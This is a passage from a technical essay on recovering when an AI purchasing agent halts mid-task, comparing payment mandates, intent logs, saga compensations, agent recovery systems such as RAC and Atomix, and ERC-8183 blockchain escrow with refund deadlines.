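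A replacement agent that never received the receipt has a harder problem. If the supplier rejected the order, a rejection receipt exists, and the replacement needs to get a copy. If the supplier accepted it, there will never be a rejection receipt, and the rule rightly prevents a second purchase. But if the order never reached the supplier, no receipt of any kind will arrive, and an agent that obeys the rule can't try again under that mandate.

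The replacement agent may not get that far, because the open mandate names the old agent's key. Unless the replacement has the matching private key, its signature will fail the check. AP2 could in principle allow one agent to pass a mandate to another, but version 0.2 doesn't specify how, so the manager will probably have to sign new open mandates for the replacement.

Those new mandates can bring back the risk of paying $24,000. The replacement has a new key and has never presented a mandate, so on a natural reading the rule does not apply to it. The supplier would receive a second valid order with new permission and could reasonably fill it. The manager is then the last safeguard and should find out what happened to the first order before signing.

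The supplier can provide the checkout receipt, and the credential provider, the processor or the card network may have the payment receipt. Someone may have to request them by hand, because AP2 leaves automated retrieval to a future version, which would use the payment mandate's transaction ID to find the checkout mandate. The workshop should keep that ID outside the agent, for the same reason as an idempotency key. Luitel notes that AP2 also doesn't specify how long firms must keep their records. Luitel proposes that every request carry a temporary reference to the task, which each firm would store. The workshop could then use that reference to find the order, the charge and the instruction.

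If nobody has a receipt at 14:05, the manager can wait until the expiry time of 14:30, after which a delayed copy of the order should fail the supplier's check. The manager can allow a little longer for any order that the supplier accepted at the last minute, ask the supplier and the credential provider again, and then sign a new mandate with much less risk of buying the copper twice. Without an expiry time, an order that neither of them had a record of might still go through later, however long the manager waited.

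### Recording the intention before acting

Receipts help only if someone knows to look for them. *Agent libOS* (Zhang, 2026) presents software that sits between an agent and the services it uses, and records each outside action before attempting it. For the copper order, the software would check the agent's permission, save a record of the intended action, check the permission again, and then contact the supplier. Afterwards it would mark the action as committed, failed or unknown.

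After a halt and restart, the software can use this record to tell three situations apart. If no intention was recorded, the agent never sent the order through this software. If one was recorded but the software can establish that sending never began, it can abandon the attempt and restore any permission it had set aside. If sending may have begun, the outcome is unknown, and the software won't resend the order on its own.

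Zhang never treats a missing reply, a timeout or a stopped program as evidence that an action did not happen. The software can ask the supplier for a receipt, but only if its developers have written a routine for that supplier. Idempotency keys make this check more reliable. If the software finds no evidence, it treats any single-use permission for the purchase as used and can flag the task for human review. The workshop's manager would then find an entry marked for attention instead of a second $12,000 bill.

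The saved intention works much like a database's write-ahead log, but it can do less. A database can use its log to restore an old balance because it controls the balance. Zhang's software does not control the supplier's orders or the bank's accounts, so it cannot restore them this way, and it does not guarantee that each action will happen exactly once.

In Zhang's main tests, the software completed all 33 tasks and passed the safety checks in each, and none of the 119 cases checked showed unauthorised effects. This is good evidence that the software enforces its permissions. Resolving a payment whose outcome is unknown also depends on whether the supplier keeps receipts and will share them, and on whether anyone can reach the software's own records in its local database.

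## Undoing steps that are already complete

Suppose the workshop's manager phones the supplier at 14:20 and learns that the $12,000 payment for the copper went through. The agent that was arranging transport and inspection has stopped, so the job is half finished. Someone has to finish the job or reverse the parts already done. Database researchers described both options in the 1980s, for tasks too long to run as a single transaction.

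### Splitting a long task into a saga

Some database tasks, such as processing an insurance claim, take hours or days, which is too long to keep records locked. Garcia-Molina and Salem (1987), in *SAGAS*, proposed splitting such a task into steps, T1 to Tn, each of which is a complete transaction that releases its locks when it commits. They called the whole task a saga. Each step Ti has a compensation, Ci, which is a further transaction that offsets what Ti did. The database guarantees that one of two sequences will run:

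- T1, T2, …, Tn
- T1, T2, …, Tj, Cj, …, C2, C1, where 0 ≤ j < n

In the first sequence, the task succeeds. In the second, it stops after j steps and the compensations run in reverse order. If j is 0, there is nothing to compensate. The last step, Tn, needs no compensation if the saga ends as soon as Tn commits.

Suppose the workshop's agent reserves a freight slot (T1), buys the copper (T2) and then fails to find an inspector (T3). C2 returns the copper for a refund, and then C1 releases the slot. The order matters because if the agent released the slot first and the supplier then refused the refund, the workshop would own copper it had no way to move.

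A compensation has to work from the current state, which may have changed since the step finished. In Garcia-Molina and Salem's example, a flight has 80 reservations and a saga adds another. The compensation has to subtract one from the current number rather than reset it to 80, because other customers may have booked or cancelled since.

### Going back or going forward

Running the compensations is called backward recovery. Forward recovery completes the missing steps instead. It needs a save-point, a stored copy of the program's state from which the program can restart. Suppose a saga takes a save-point after T2, completes T3 and crashes during T4. The database discards the unfinished T4, runs C3 to compensate for T3, and restarts the program from the save-point. The compensation is necessary because the save-point predates T3, so the restarted program will run T3 again.

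If the database takes a save-point before every step, it never has to undo completed steps, so nobody needs to write compensations. This works only if every step eventually succeeds when repeated. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest interest payments on bank accounts as a suitable case. Buying copper is less suitable because the supplier may have sold out.

A halt gives less reason to undo completed steps than a failed step does. If no inspector is available, the plan itself has hit an obstacle, but if the model provider has an outage, the plan may still be good, and cancelling the copper order could cost more than finishing the job.

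However, forward recovery is less predictable with an agent than with a fixed program. A restarted program carries out the same next step, but a replacement model may read the same log and choose a different one. Prices and delivery dates may also have changed since the halt.

### What a compensation leaves behind

A database normally rolls back an unfinished transaction before anyone else can use the new values. A compensation runs after the step has committed, when others may already have acted on its result. In the conference version of their paper, Garcia-Molina and Salem note that the database does not notify or stop them. A traveller who found the flight full while the agent held the last seat may have booked elsewhere, and won't necessarily hear that the seat is free again. If other agents have based their work on the step, the effects can spread much further.

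Mohammadi and colleagues describe a holiday booking that shows how much compensations can differ. Suppose the agent books a refundable flight for €600 and a hotel for €400, emails the details to a friend who is coming along, and then fails to get a car.

| Completed step | Compensation | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Refundable flight, €600 | Cancel it and collect the refund | No cost, once the refund arrives |
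| Hotel, €400, with a €60 cancellation fee | Cancel it and pay the fee | A loss of €60 |
| Email confirming the trip | Send a correction | Anything the friend did after reading the first email |

All three compensations can run exactly as planned and still leave the customer €60 poorer and the friend with a non-refundable ticket.

Garcia-Molina and Salem acknowledge that some actions are hard to offset. They suggest following a mistaken letter with a second one that explains the problem, and asking the bank to stop payment on a mistaken cheque. They say it may be impossible to undo a step that fires a missile.

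Compensations can also become more expensive over time. Suppose the hotel's cancellation fee rises from €60 to the full €400 at 18:00. If the agent is still running when the car booking fails at 14:00, it can cancel the hotel for €60. If a halt as long as the ChatGPT Work fault of August 2026 keeps it offline until 19:24, the customer loses the €400. Anyone taking over from a halted agent therefore needs the cancellation deadlines as well as a list of what to cancel.

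A compensation can also fail. If its code has a bug, running it again will probably produce the same error, and the saga can neither finish nor go back. Garcia-Molina and Salem suggest keeping an alternative version of the code, or having a programmer repair it while the saga waits. The wait does little harm inside a database, because the saga holds no locks. With a hotel booking, though, the cancellation deadline gets closer while the programmer works. And repairing code won't help if the supplier refuses to take the copper back.

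### Steps chosen during the run

The programmer of an ordinary saga knows the steps in advance and can write a compensation for each, but many agents choose a step only after seeing the result of the previous one. Perera and colleagues argue that developers cannot realistically write recovery code for such agents, because they would have to anticipate every path an agent might take. The recovery software has to determine which steps took effect and in what order, which action reverses each one, and what information that action needs, such as an airline's confirmation reference.

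Garcia-Molina and Salem's 1987 paper provides part of the solution. An ordinary database can undo a transaction using only its log, but a saga also needs the code for its compensations, so that code must survive a crash. The paper describes two ways to store it. The first step can save all the code the saga might need, or the database can save each compensation just before the matching step commits.

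Saving compensations one at a time would suit an agent, because the software around the model could record "cancel this flight" as soon as the model chose to book it. That record would lack the airline's confirmation reference until the airline replied. If the agent were halted before then, someone would have to find the reference another way, perhaps using an idempotency key saved before the booking.

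Garcia-Molina and Salem also discuss a task that withdraws money in one step and deposits it elsewhere two steps later. If the program keeps the amount only in its own memory, an auditor who checks the database between those steps won't find the money. They recommend recording the amount in the database as funds in transit. The same precaution makes sense for an agent. If the reason $12,000 left an account is stored only in the agent's memory, it may be lost when the agent stops.

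### Planning the cancellations or reversing the log

*SagaLLM* (Chang and Geng, 2025) also prepares compensations in advance, but uses a language model to help with the planning. Its example is a round trip from San Francisco to Berlin and Cologne on a budget of $5,000. The model drafts itineraries and the user picks one. The system turns the chosen itinerary into five bookings, each paired with a cancellation that follows the airline, hotel or railway's terms. It stores the confirmation numbers, cancellation deadlines and links between bookings outside the model's working memory. If a booking fails, the system cancels those already made and replans the affected part of the trip.

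This could be useful after a halt, because the list of cancellations exists before the first booking is made. Chang and Geng say their saved records make compensation reliable even when the original agents are unavailable.

Their tests did not examine that claim. They ran four scheduling problems in March 2025 on models that newer ones have long since surpassed. In one problem, guests are travelling to a wedding when an accident at 13:00 triples journey times to and from Boston's airport. DeepSeek R1's new plan had the driver leave for the airport at 13:05, although under the original plan the driver had already arrived there by 12:40. A model that loses track of a completed journey might also lose track of a completed booking, which is a good reason to keep the record outside the model. But compensation in these tests only meant changing timetable entries, so they did not cover problems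 such as a hotel charging a fee or a supplier refusing a refund.

RAC, the system built by Perera and colleagues, lets the agent choose its steps freely and works out the compensations afterwards. It writes a "pending" entry in a persistent log before each tool call, then marks the call as completed or failed. If retries and alternatives fail, it compensates for later steps before the earlier steps those depended on.

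RAC looks for each compensation in the developer's settings and in the tool's own description, where a label can pair "book_flight" with "cancel_flight". If it finds nothing, it asks a language model. RAC then gives the agent a summary of what it has cancelled, so the agent doesn't have to work this out while deciding what to do next.

This approach can handle steps that nobody foresaw. Its main drawback is that the current version reverses every completed step. If the agent had bought printer paper and then failed to book a car, RAC would try to cancel the paper order too.

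#### When the third booking fails

Perera and colleagues compared RAC with SagaLLM and with two agents built on LangGraph, a common framework for agents. One was a plain agent, and the other had recovery instructions and examples in its prompt. In the group-booking task, an agent had to book unrelated flights for three people, one at a time. The test system always rejected the third booking, so the agent had to cancel the first two. Two other tasks involved scheduling jobs on machines that broke down temporarily or permanently.

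Each system ran each task three times with each of two models, Gemini 2.5 Flash and the more advanced GPT-5.4. The table shows how many of the three runs succeeded.

| Task | Model | Plain agent | Agent with recovery prompt | SagaLLM, repaired | RAC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Temporary breakdowns | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Temporary breakdowns | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| Permanent breakdowns | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
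| Permanent breakdowns | GPT-5.4 | 3 | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Group booking | Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Group booking | GPT-5.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

RAC did well on the breakdowns. On the group booking, it beat SagaLLM by one run with Gemini. This is very weak evidence, because two successes in three runs are compatible with a true success rate from about 9% to 99%.

With GPT-5.4, no system completed the group booking even once. Perera and colleagues suspect that the model hallucinated, but say they need more results to draw firm conclusions. The failure is surprising for RAC, which is designed to recover without relying on the agent's reasoning. RAC may have failed because it used a language model in these runs to identify the compensations and their inputs, and a mistake there could have spoiled the cancellations. The team also built a version with compensations specified by hand, but they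 report no group-booking results for it.

Another weakness of the comparison is that SagaLLM's scores may partly reflect repairs that Perera and colleagues made to its published code. They had trouble running the code and wrote to its authors, who did not reply. They then added the missing start of the booking phase, adapted the prompts to a newer version of LangGraph and fixed errors in the code that the model generated. They published the repaired version so that others could check it.

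Some runs also carried out far more compensations than needed. In an extra run of the permanent-breakdown task without the usual limits, SagaLLM replanned 10 times and carried out about 34,000 unnecessary compensations before giving up. On the group booking, the results list 15 compensations for RAC, although each run required only two cancellations. The tools were simulated, so this did no damage, but with real hotels and airlines, each unnecessary cancellation could bring a fee.

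The choice between the two systems mattered much less on easier tasks. Perera and colleagues also tested them with Gemini on τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. RAC and SagaLLM both succeeded in 97% of the airline cases, and their scores were within two percentage points of each other in retail and telecoms. An agent could also succeed in these tests by declining a request without leaving side effects.

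### When no compensation is known

If RAC cannot find a compensation for a tool, it treats the tool as having no side effects. Perera and colleagues explain this with the example of a command that prints text, which has no "unprint" counterpart. If RAC raised an error every time it failed to find a compensation, it would constantly interrupt normal work.

The assumption is reasonable for printing text but dangerous for sending an email or making an irrevocable bank transfer. Some of the most serious actions have no compensation because nobody can reverse them. After a failed holiday booking, RAC could cancel the flight and the hotel, skip the email and finish without an error. Nothing would then prompt the customer to contact the friend. Tools that take irreversible actions don't seem rare, judging by how many Waghmare and Sufi put in the most severe class of their draft classification.

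Perera and colleagues acknowledge that no compensation system can reverse an action that has no compensation. They suggest that future versions could let users decide what to do or use a language model to judge whether a tool has side effects. Even when reversal is impossible, the software can still tell people which actions it has not reversed. To do this, it needs to distinguish tools that change nothing from tools that change something permanently, and to treat a tool as unresolved if there is no record of which kind it is.

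When a group of actions fails, Atomix, a system built by Mohammadi and colleagues, labels each effect according to whether it was cleaned up and reports any leftovers to the operator. In one test, the researchers made 30% of compensating actions, which undo completed steps, fail. The labels matched what had been left behind in all 600 transactions. With the labelling switched off, the system reported all 600 as clean, although 36 had left something behind. A manager who takes over from a halted agent could find an accurate list of leftovers more useful than a partial reversal that looks complete.

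### Holding back irreversible actions

Delaying an irreversible action is better than taking it too early and looking for a compensation later. Atomix runs reversible actions, such as hotel bookings, immediately and stores a compensation for each. It holds irreversible ones, such as emails, until the other actions in the group can settle.

For the holiday, Atomix waits until every tool call has finished, then closes the group to new actions. It checks that no earlier work affecting the same bookings could still arrive, and that nothing the agent relied on has changed since the agent read it. It sends the confirmation email only after these checks pass. If the car booking fails, Atomix discards the email and cancels the other bookings.

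To test this, Mohammadi and colleagues set up 500 cases in which an email should not go out because the surrounding task had failed or been abandoned. They ran 100 trials for each of five causes, including a tool failure, a timeout and out-of-date information.

| Method | Invalid emails sent, out of 500 |
|---|---|
| Atomix | 0 |
| Separate try, confirm and cancel steps for each tool | 0 |
| Locks with a log and rollback | 0 |
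| Checkpoint replay | 200 |
| Saga-style compensation | 400 |
| No protection | 500 |

Every method sent all 500 emails that should have gone out, so Atomix did not achieve its result by blocking everything. Saga-style compensation did badly because it acts only after the email has gone. Checkpoint replay restores the agent to a saved state and runs it again, but the email may already have been sent by then.

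Two other methods matched Atomix, so this is better evidence for holding emails back than for Atomix in particular. The methods differed mainly in how much code each tool needed, which was about 17 lines for Atomix, 50 for try-confirm-cancel and 30 for locks with a log. Atomix depends on correct labels. When the researchers deliberately mislabelled the irreversible action, 300 of the 500 invalid emails went out.

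An agent can't hold back an action if it needs the result to continue. The workshop's agent might need to ask the supplier about delivery on Thursday before booking a lorry, and it won't get an answer if the question stays in a queue. Holding actions back also doesn't ensure that either all of them take effect or none do. If Atomix releases two irreversible actions and the second fails, it can't recall the first. Mohammadi and colleagues say that no software above the level of the tools can prevent this, because the outside services would have to support a joint commit.

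#### Recovery when tool calls fail

Mohammadi and colleagues also used GPT-4.1 to measure recovery on 30 simulated retail tasks. Each tool call had a 30% chance of a fault, a rate they chose to stress the methods. A run counted as a clean success if the agent finished the task without leaving unwanted effects, duplicates or failed compensations.

With faults, Atomix had 17 clean successes out of 30 (57%) and checkpoint replay had 16 (53%), while the other methods had success rates between 0% and 7%. Without faults, Atomix completed 6 of 10 tasks, so the faults seem to have had little effect on it. Its lead over checkpoint replay could be due to chance. In a larger comparison, Atomix succeeded in 67 of 114 trials and checkpoint replay in 61, which is also a statistical tie.

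Checkpoint replay fell behind Atomix when the task ended with an irreversible action. In another test, four agents competed to change two orders and then sent confirmations. With a 30% fault rate, 65% of Atomix's runs were error-free, compared with 25% for checkpoint replay.

The researchers built their own versions of the rival methods into the same test software, so the low scores for saga-style compensation are weak evidence of how SagaLLM or RAC would perform. The scores do show how much trouble an in-doubt step can cause. When the only faults were actions that took effect but whose replies never arrived, at a rate of 10%, Atomix succeeded in 63% of tasks, compared with 43% for saga-style compensation and 30% with no protection.

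### Killing the agent and its recovery software

In nearly all of these experiments, the recovery software was still running when the fault occurred. Perera and colleagues made bookings fail and machines break down, and RAC received the errors. Mohammadi and colleagues made tool calls fail, time out or happen twice, and Atomix could still respond. Tests like these don't show what happens when a host outage also stops the recovery software.

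The recent system in *Agentic Transaction* (Sun, Wang and Li, August 2026) does not fill this gap. The paper defines an agentic transaction broadly enough to include outside actions that need compensation, but its experiments cover data analysis. The agent explores some files, writes and runs code, and checks the result. If the check fails, the agent discards the attempt and tries again.

The paper's agent scored 74.6% on KramaBench, a set of 104 data-science tasks based on about 1,700 files, compared with 64.0% for Anthropic's Claude Code using the same Qwen model. In one group of tasks, the score fell from 90.0% to 78.3% when failed attempts could affect later ones. This is good evidence for keeping failed work separate. But the agent could discard that work without asking anyone, because it consisted of files and notes in its own workspace rather than transactions with others, such as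 an airline seat sale or a copper shipment.

Mohammadi and colleagues came closest to testing a halt. In a set of small tests, they simulated killing the program at four points around a single action, running 50 trials at each point with one local SQLite database.

| When the program stopped | Lost actions, out of 50 | Duplicate actions, out of 50 |
|---|---|---|
| Before logging the planned action | 50 | 0 |
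| After logging it, before carrying it out | 50 | 0 |
| After carrying it out, before marking it complete | 0 | 0 |
| After marking it complete | 0 | 0 |

The software never carried out an action twice, which is the right result for the $12,000 payment. The lost actions had not yet happened when the program stopped. But these tests used a database on the same machine, not a supplier with its own records, and they did not check whether the software went on to cancel earlier bookings. Mohammadi and colleagues do not claim that Atomix is safe against crashes when it runs across several machines. None of the papers by Chang and Geng, Perera and colleagues, or Sun and colleagues reports a test that kills the agent and its recovery software together.

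The designs suggest what would happen if the host failed after the agent had booked the flight and the hotel. With Atomix, the confirmation email should still be held back and would never reach the friend, but both bookings would stand. With RAC, the log would show both completed bookings if its storage survived. However, RAC starts reversing steps in response to an error, and Perera and colleagues describe no process that looks for unfinished work after a restart. They say that RAC's recovery manager can run as a separate service, which might survive if it were on another host.

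In one of Garcia-Molina and Salem's designs, a separate program called the saga daemon runs all the time, and the operating system restarts it after a crash. The daemon then searches the stored records for unfinished sagas and runs the compensations or the missing steps. For an agent, such a program would need to run on a different host, because on the agent's own host it could do nothing while that host was down.

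Even then, it might not be able to act. If the model provider has an outage, RAC cannot use that provider's model to find a compensation, so developers would need to specify compensations beforehand or arrange access to another model. If someone has revoked the agent's credentials, the recovery program needs its own permission to cancel bookings. A payment freeze could stop it from paying the hotel's €60 fee.

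A more useful experiment would be to shut down both the agent and its recovery software after the second booking in the group-booking task, leave them off for several hours, then start a replacement on another machine with only the stored records. The researchers would count the remaining bookings, any duplicates and the fees, and repeat the test with the model provider unavailable or the old credentials revoked.

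## Escrow that returns money after a deadline

A recovery program or a person, such as a manager, has to carry out a compensation. A commitment can end without the halted agent if it has an expiry, a deadline after which the other side no longer has to keep it open. The card hold and the AP2 mandate in the workshop's copper purchase both have one.

In escrow, a payer hands money to a third party, which pays it out once the payee has met agreed conditions. If the escrow has a deadline, the payer can get the money back after it passes. The workshop's $2,000 for the inspection is in escrow with a deadline of 18:00.

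### Rights that lapse unless renewed

In computing, a right with a built-in expiry is called a lease. Gray and Cheriton (1989), in *Leases*, proposed leases for computers that keep local copies of files from a shared server. (This is Cary Gray, not the Gray who wrote *The Transaction Concept*.)

A computer that reads a file gets a lease on it for, say, 10 seconds. During that time, it can reread its copy without contacting the server, and the server won't let any other computer change the file without the leaseholder's approval. If the leaseholder crashes and can't give approval, the server waits for the lease to run out, so the crash delays the other computers by at most 10 seconds. The bank in the two-phase commit example had no such limit.

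A working computer can renew its lease, so a short term doesn't prevent it from finishing. Renewals require extra messages, but not many. If a computer reads a file R times a second and the lease lasts t seconds, each request to the server covers about 1 + Rt reads. Gray and Cheriton measured R at 0.864 on their own system, so a 10-second lease covers about 9.6 reads. That cuts these requests to roughly 10% of the number needed to check before every read. With a 10-second lease, the server's total traffic was only 4.5% higher than with leases that never expired.

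Leases depend on clocks, so a server whose clock runs fast may let someone change a file while the leaseholder still treats its lease as valid. Gray and Cheriton also point out that an idle computer can keep renewing leases on files it isn't using, which hinders others. The same problem could arise during a model outage if the software on an agent's host kept renewing a reservation that the agent could no longer use.

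An escrow deadline only makes a refund possible. A person or program still has to trigger it because the money has to move, whereas a leased right ends when the lease lapses. Triggering the refund is easier than arranging a compensation if the escrow's rules don't require the payee's agreement or the halted agent's credentials.

### The states of a job under ERC-8183

*ERC-8183* (Crapis, Lim and colleagues, 2026) is a draft standard for escrow between agents on the Ethereum blockchain. It specifies a contract, meaning a program on the blockchain and not a legal agreement. The client pays for a job, the provider does the work, and the evaluator decides whether the provider gets the money. Each is a blockchain address, so a person, an agent or another contract could fill any of the roles. A critic in the Ethereum Magicians forum thread *ERC-8183* objected to the standard's title, "Agentic Commerce",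 for this reason.

A job is always in one of six states:

| State | Where the money is | What can happen next |
|---|---|---|
| Open | With the client | The client can fund the job or reject it |
| Funded | In escrow | The provider can submit work; the evaluator can reject the job; after the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund |
| Submitted | In escrow | The evaluator can approve or reject the work; after the deadline, anyone can trigger a refund |
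| Completed | With the provider, less any fees | Nothing |
| Rejected | With the client | Nothing |
| Expired | With the client | Nothing |

Once the client has funded a job, it cannot withdraw the money on its own, which protects a provider that has started work. The client sets the deadline when it creates the job, and the standard has no function for extending it, so an escrow, unlike a lease, cannot be renewed.

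Developers can attach an add-on contract, called a hook, that runs before and after most steps. For example, a hook could check the provider's reputation before the client pays. But a faulty or malicious hook can block every step it is attached to. Crapis and colleagues exempt the refund function, claimRefund, from hooks so that no hook can block the client's refund after the deadline.

Other parties could still prevent a refund. In the sample code published with the standard, an administrator can replace the whole contract, including the refund function. A stablecoin issuer could also prevent a refund by blocking the client's address.

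### When the client, the provider or the evaluator stops

Suppose the workshop's escrow follows ERC-8183. The workshop's agent is the client, the inspection agent is the provider, and an agent at a testing laboratory is the evaluator. At 14:00 the job is in the Funded state.

**If the client halts**, as the workshop's agent did, the job suffers little harm. The inspection agent can still submit its report, and the evaluator can still approve it and release the $2,000. But the contract stores only a short reference to the work, such as a cryptographic fingerprint, so if the inspection agent sends the report itself to the workshop's halted agent, the workshop may pay for a report that nobody reads. And if the manager has since cancelled the copper and no longer wants an inspection, only the evaluator can call it off before 18:00.

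**The provider halts.** If the inspection agent stops before submitting anything, the $2,000 stays in escrow until 18:00, unless the evaluator rejects the job sooner. The workshop can't pass the job to another inspector, because the client cannot change the provider once it has named one. The workshop can create a second job with another $2,000, but if the first inspector then recovers and submits its report, the workshop could pay for both inspections. If the inspection agent halts after submitting, it loses nothing, since the evaluator can approve the work without it.

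**The evaluator halts.** Suppose the inspection agent submits a good report at 16:40, and at 16:45 the evaluator's model provider has a 78-minute outage. Someone triggers the refund at 18:00, three minutes before the evaluator comes back. The workshop gets its $2,000 back and may already have the report, while the inspector gets nothing for finished work. The inspector can't appeal through the contract, because Crapis and colleagues left out dispute resolution.

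An inspector should therefore find out who the evaluator is before starting. The standard allows the client to be its own evaluator. If it was, the halt at 14:00 would have removed the only party able to approve the report. A separate evaluator helps little if it runs on the same model as the client, because an outage of that model would halt both.

In the *ERC-8183* thread, a developer from ThoughtProof, a verification project, described a more elaborate evaluator in which at least three independent models judge the work and must reach a consensus. This guards against one model's poor judgement, but it could make halts more likely, depending on the voting rule. If each of three models is unavailable 1% of the time, independently of the others, an evaluator that needs all three will be stuck about 3% of the time, compared with about 0.03% for one that needs only two.

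The same rule would settle most disagreements. The developer reported a small test in which Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-5.4 and DeepSeek Chat disagreed on 10 of 50 borderline cases. If payment required a unanimous vote, the provider in each of those cases might get no decision before the deadline, and would then lose as much as if an evaluator had been offline.

Another participant in the thread argued that escrow should pay out by default, since disputes should be rare. The inspector would then be paid even if the evaluator were halted. But the workshop's agent is halted too and couldn't object to a bad report, so the workshop would pay for it. One compromise would be to refund the client if the provider submitted nothing by the deadline, and to pay the provider if it submitted work and nobody objected within, say, a day. The manager would then have until the following afternoon to read the report.

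### Claiming the refund, and late approvals

Ethereum contracts have no timers and run only when someone sends them a transaction and pays the network's fee. If nobody calls claimRefund at 18:00, the $2,000 stays in the contract.

Crapis and colleagues recommend letting anyone call the refund function, which is safe because the money always goes to the client's address. The workshop could schedule a small program on a different host to do this. The program would need a little cryptocurrency for the fee but no access to the workshop's funds, so it would still work if someone had revoked the agent's credentials. The workshop shouldn't rely on strangers to call the function, because they would get no reward for it.

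The standard also permits developers to restrict the refund so that only the client can claim it. The workshop would then need its halted agent's private key to get the money back, and expiry would lose much of its advantage over compensation.

The job also stays open to approval until someone claims the refund, because neither the submission function nor the approval function in the sample code checks the deadline. If nobody has called claimRefund when the evaluator comes back at 18:03, it can still approve the report and pay the inspector. The inspection agent could even submit its report for the first time at 18:05. If an approval and a refund arrive at almost the same moment, whichever the blockchain processes first closes the job and the other fails, so the contract never pays out the $2,000 twice.

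This leniency helps an inspector whose evaluator was briefly offline, but only if the client is slow to claim the refund. A client whose program claims it right at the deadline will nearly always get the money first. The workshop's manager may also see "expires 18:00" and spend the $2,000 on another inspection before the refund has arrived. Separate deadlines would be clearer, for example 18:00 for submitting work and 20:00 for judging it, with no refund for submitted work in between.

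### When the money has already left escrow

A refund can return only what is still in escrow. Crapis and colleagues include an example in which most of the client's money isn't. A client hires a provider to convert one kind of token into another, and gives it the capital to do so. Suppose the workshop wants to turn $20,000 of USDC into DAI, another dollar stablecoin, for a fee of $40:

1. The client funds the job. The contract puts the $40 in escrow, and a hook takes the $20,000 from the client and forwards it to the provider.
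2. The provider exchanges the USDC for DAI.
3. The provider submits the job, and the hook takes the DAI from it and holds it.
4. The evaluator approves. The contract pays the provider $40, and the hook sends the DAI to a buyer that the client chose in advance.

The hook stops the provider from claiming the fee without handing over the DAI. It doesn't stop the provider from halting with the capital. If that happens between the first and third steps, the deadline refund returns $40 and the provider still has the other $20,000:

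| Where the job stops | What the deadline refund returns | Who holds the capital |
|---|---|---|
| Provider halts before the exchange | $40 | The provider, in USDC |
| Provider halts during the exchange | $40 | The provider, or the exchange service it was using |
| Provider halts after the exchange, before submitting | $40 | The provider, in DAI |
| Evaluator halts after submission | $40 | The hook, until the provider takes the DAI back |

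If only the halted agent's software can use the provider's private key, the money is stuck at that address. If someone else has the key, they can return the capital, but the contract can't make them do so.

In the final row, the client can be left short even though the provider has done everything right by that point. After the deadline, the provider can call a separate function on the hook to recover the DAI. The hook also returns the DAI to the provider if the evaluator rejects the work. This would be fair if the provider had used its own capital, but the client supplied it, and the example includes no step for paying it back. The workshop would have $40 and would have to ask for the rest.

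Crapis and colleagues advise that only people who understand the risks should use hooks that hold extra tokens, and they recommend simpler arrangements for most jobs. The workshop could also split the conversion into ten jobs of $2,000 and start each only after the previous one was complete. A provider that halted would then hold at most $2,000, though the workshop would pay ten sets of network fees. The workshop could instead require the provider to deposit $20,000 of its own as security, but few small providers could afford that. If both tokens are on the same blockchain, a contract could make the whole exchange in one atomic transaction, so the provider would never hold the capital.

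Trading positions raise a similar difficulty. A participant in the forum thread proposed using two linked jobs, one to open the position and another to close it.

### How long to wait

A longer deadline gives slow providers time to finish valid work that could otherwise be wasted, but the client waits longer for a refund if the provider halts. The minimum deadline in the sample code is just over five minutes, which would rarely be enough for an inspection.

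Suppose 100 inspectors are working normally. Of these, 80 finish within two hours, 95 within four, 99 within eight and all within 24. Each report that misses the deadline wastes $500 of work. Two more inspectors have halted for good, and each hour spent waiting for one of them costs the client $60 in delays. If clients claim refunds as soon as they can, the costs are:

| Deadline | Late reports | Wasted work | Waiting for 2 halted inspectors | Total | Total if 20 had halted |
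|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 hours | 20 | $10,000 | $240 | $10,240 | $12,400 |
| 4 hours | 5 | $2,500 | $480 | $2,980 | $7,300 |
| 8 hours | 1 | $500 | $960 | $1,460 | $10,100 |
| 24 hours | 0 | $0 | $2,880 | $2,880 | $28,800 |

Of these deadlines, eight hours is the cheapest with two halted inspectors, and four hours is the cheapest with 20. The figures are invented, but in general, the more often providers halt for good, the shorter the deadline should be. Brief outages favor a longer deadline, because a provider or evaluator that will be back in 78 minutes needs extra time.

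Inspectors lose the wasted work and clients bear the delays, but the client chooses the deadline. A client thinking only of its own delays would pick two hours, which is the worst choice for inspectors and clients combined when only two inspectors have halted. Inspectors could refuse jobs with that deadline or charge more for them.

Renewal would ease this trade-off. A contract could set a one-hour deadline and extend it by an hour each time the provider delivered part of the work. The client would then wait about an hour if the inspector was halted, while a slow inspector could keep working. Tying each extension to finished work would prevent a halted agent's software from renewing the deadline indefinitely.

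### When a company keeps the records

A company could offer the same escrow by keeping the money in a bank account and promising to return it after a deadline. The client would then depend on the company staying in business and on its records matching the bank's. When Synapse Financial Technologies collapsed in 2024, its records did not match its partner banks', and many customers lost access to their money.

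Synapse kept the kind of records an escrow service would need, though it was not one itself. Its software connected finance apps such as Yotta to the banks that held their customers' money. Much of that money was in pooled accounts, and Synapse tracked how much belonged to each customer. In its *Adversary Proceeding Complaint* (2025), the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau alleges that by September 2023 Synapse and one of the banks, Evolve, both knew that Evolve held tens of millions of dollars less than it should have, and each blamed the other.

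Synapse filed for bankruptcy on 22 April 2024. It had a buyer, but the sale depended on resolving the shortfall, and the two companies couldn't agree. On 11 May, Evolve lost access to the online dashboard that showed customers' balances, and Synapse stopped sending its daily ledger reports. Evolve and another bank, Lineage, froze all activity for the apps' customers, who could not use their cards, withdraw money or receive their wages.

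The Wirecard freeze of 2020 lasted four days, but Synapse's customers waited weeks or months, some of them over eight months, while the banks tried to work out who owned what. Banking Dive reported on a Yotta customer earning $17 an hour who had saved nearly $27,000 towards a house and still couldn't access it after six months. Fortune (2025) reported that another customer spent months trying to trace her savings, then learned she would receive $500.

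A refund deadline would not have helped these people, because the banks didn't know how much to return to each of them and didn't have enough for everyone. An ERC-8183 contract is safer in this respect because it marks a job as funded in the same transaction that brings the money in. Its records and holdings should therefore agree unless the code is faulty or an administrator changes it.

Estimates of the Synapse shortfall vary. The CFPB's *Synapse Financial Technologies, Inc* puts it at $60 million to $90 million, while American Banker's *Synapse bankruptcy dismissed, CFPB may start paying victims* cites the bankruptcy trustee's figure of up to $95 million. Mikula (2025), in *CFPB Allocates $46 Million To Synapse/Evolve Victims In First-Ever Fintech Bailout*, notes that early court filings implied a smaller gap, with about $265 million owed and $219 million held.

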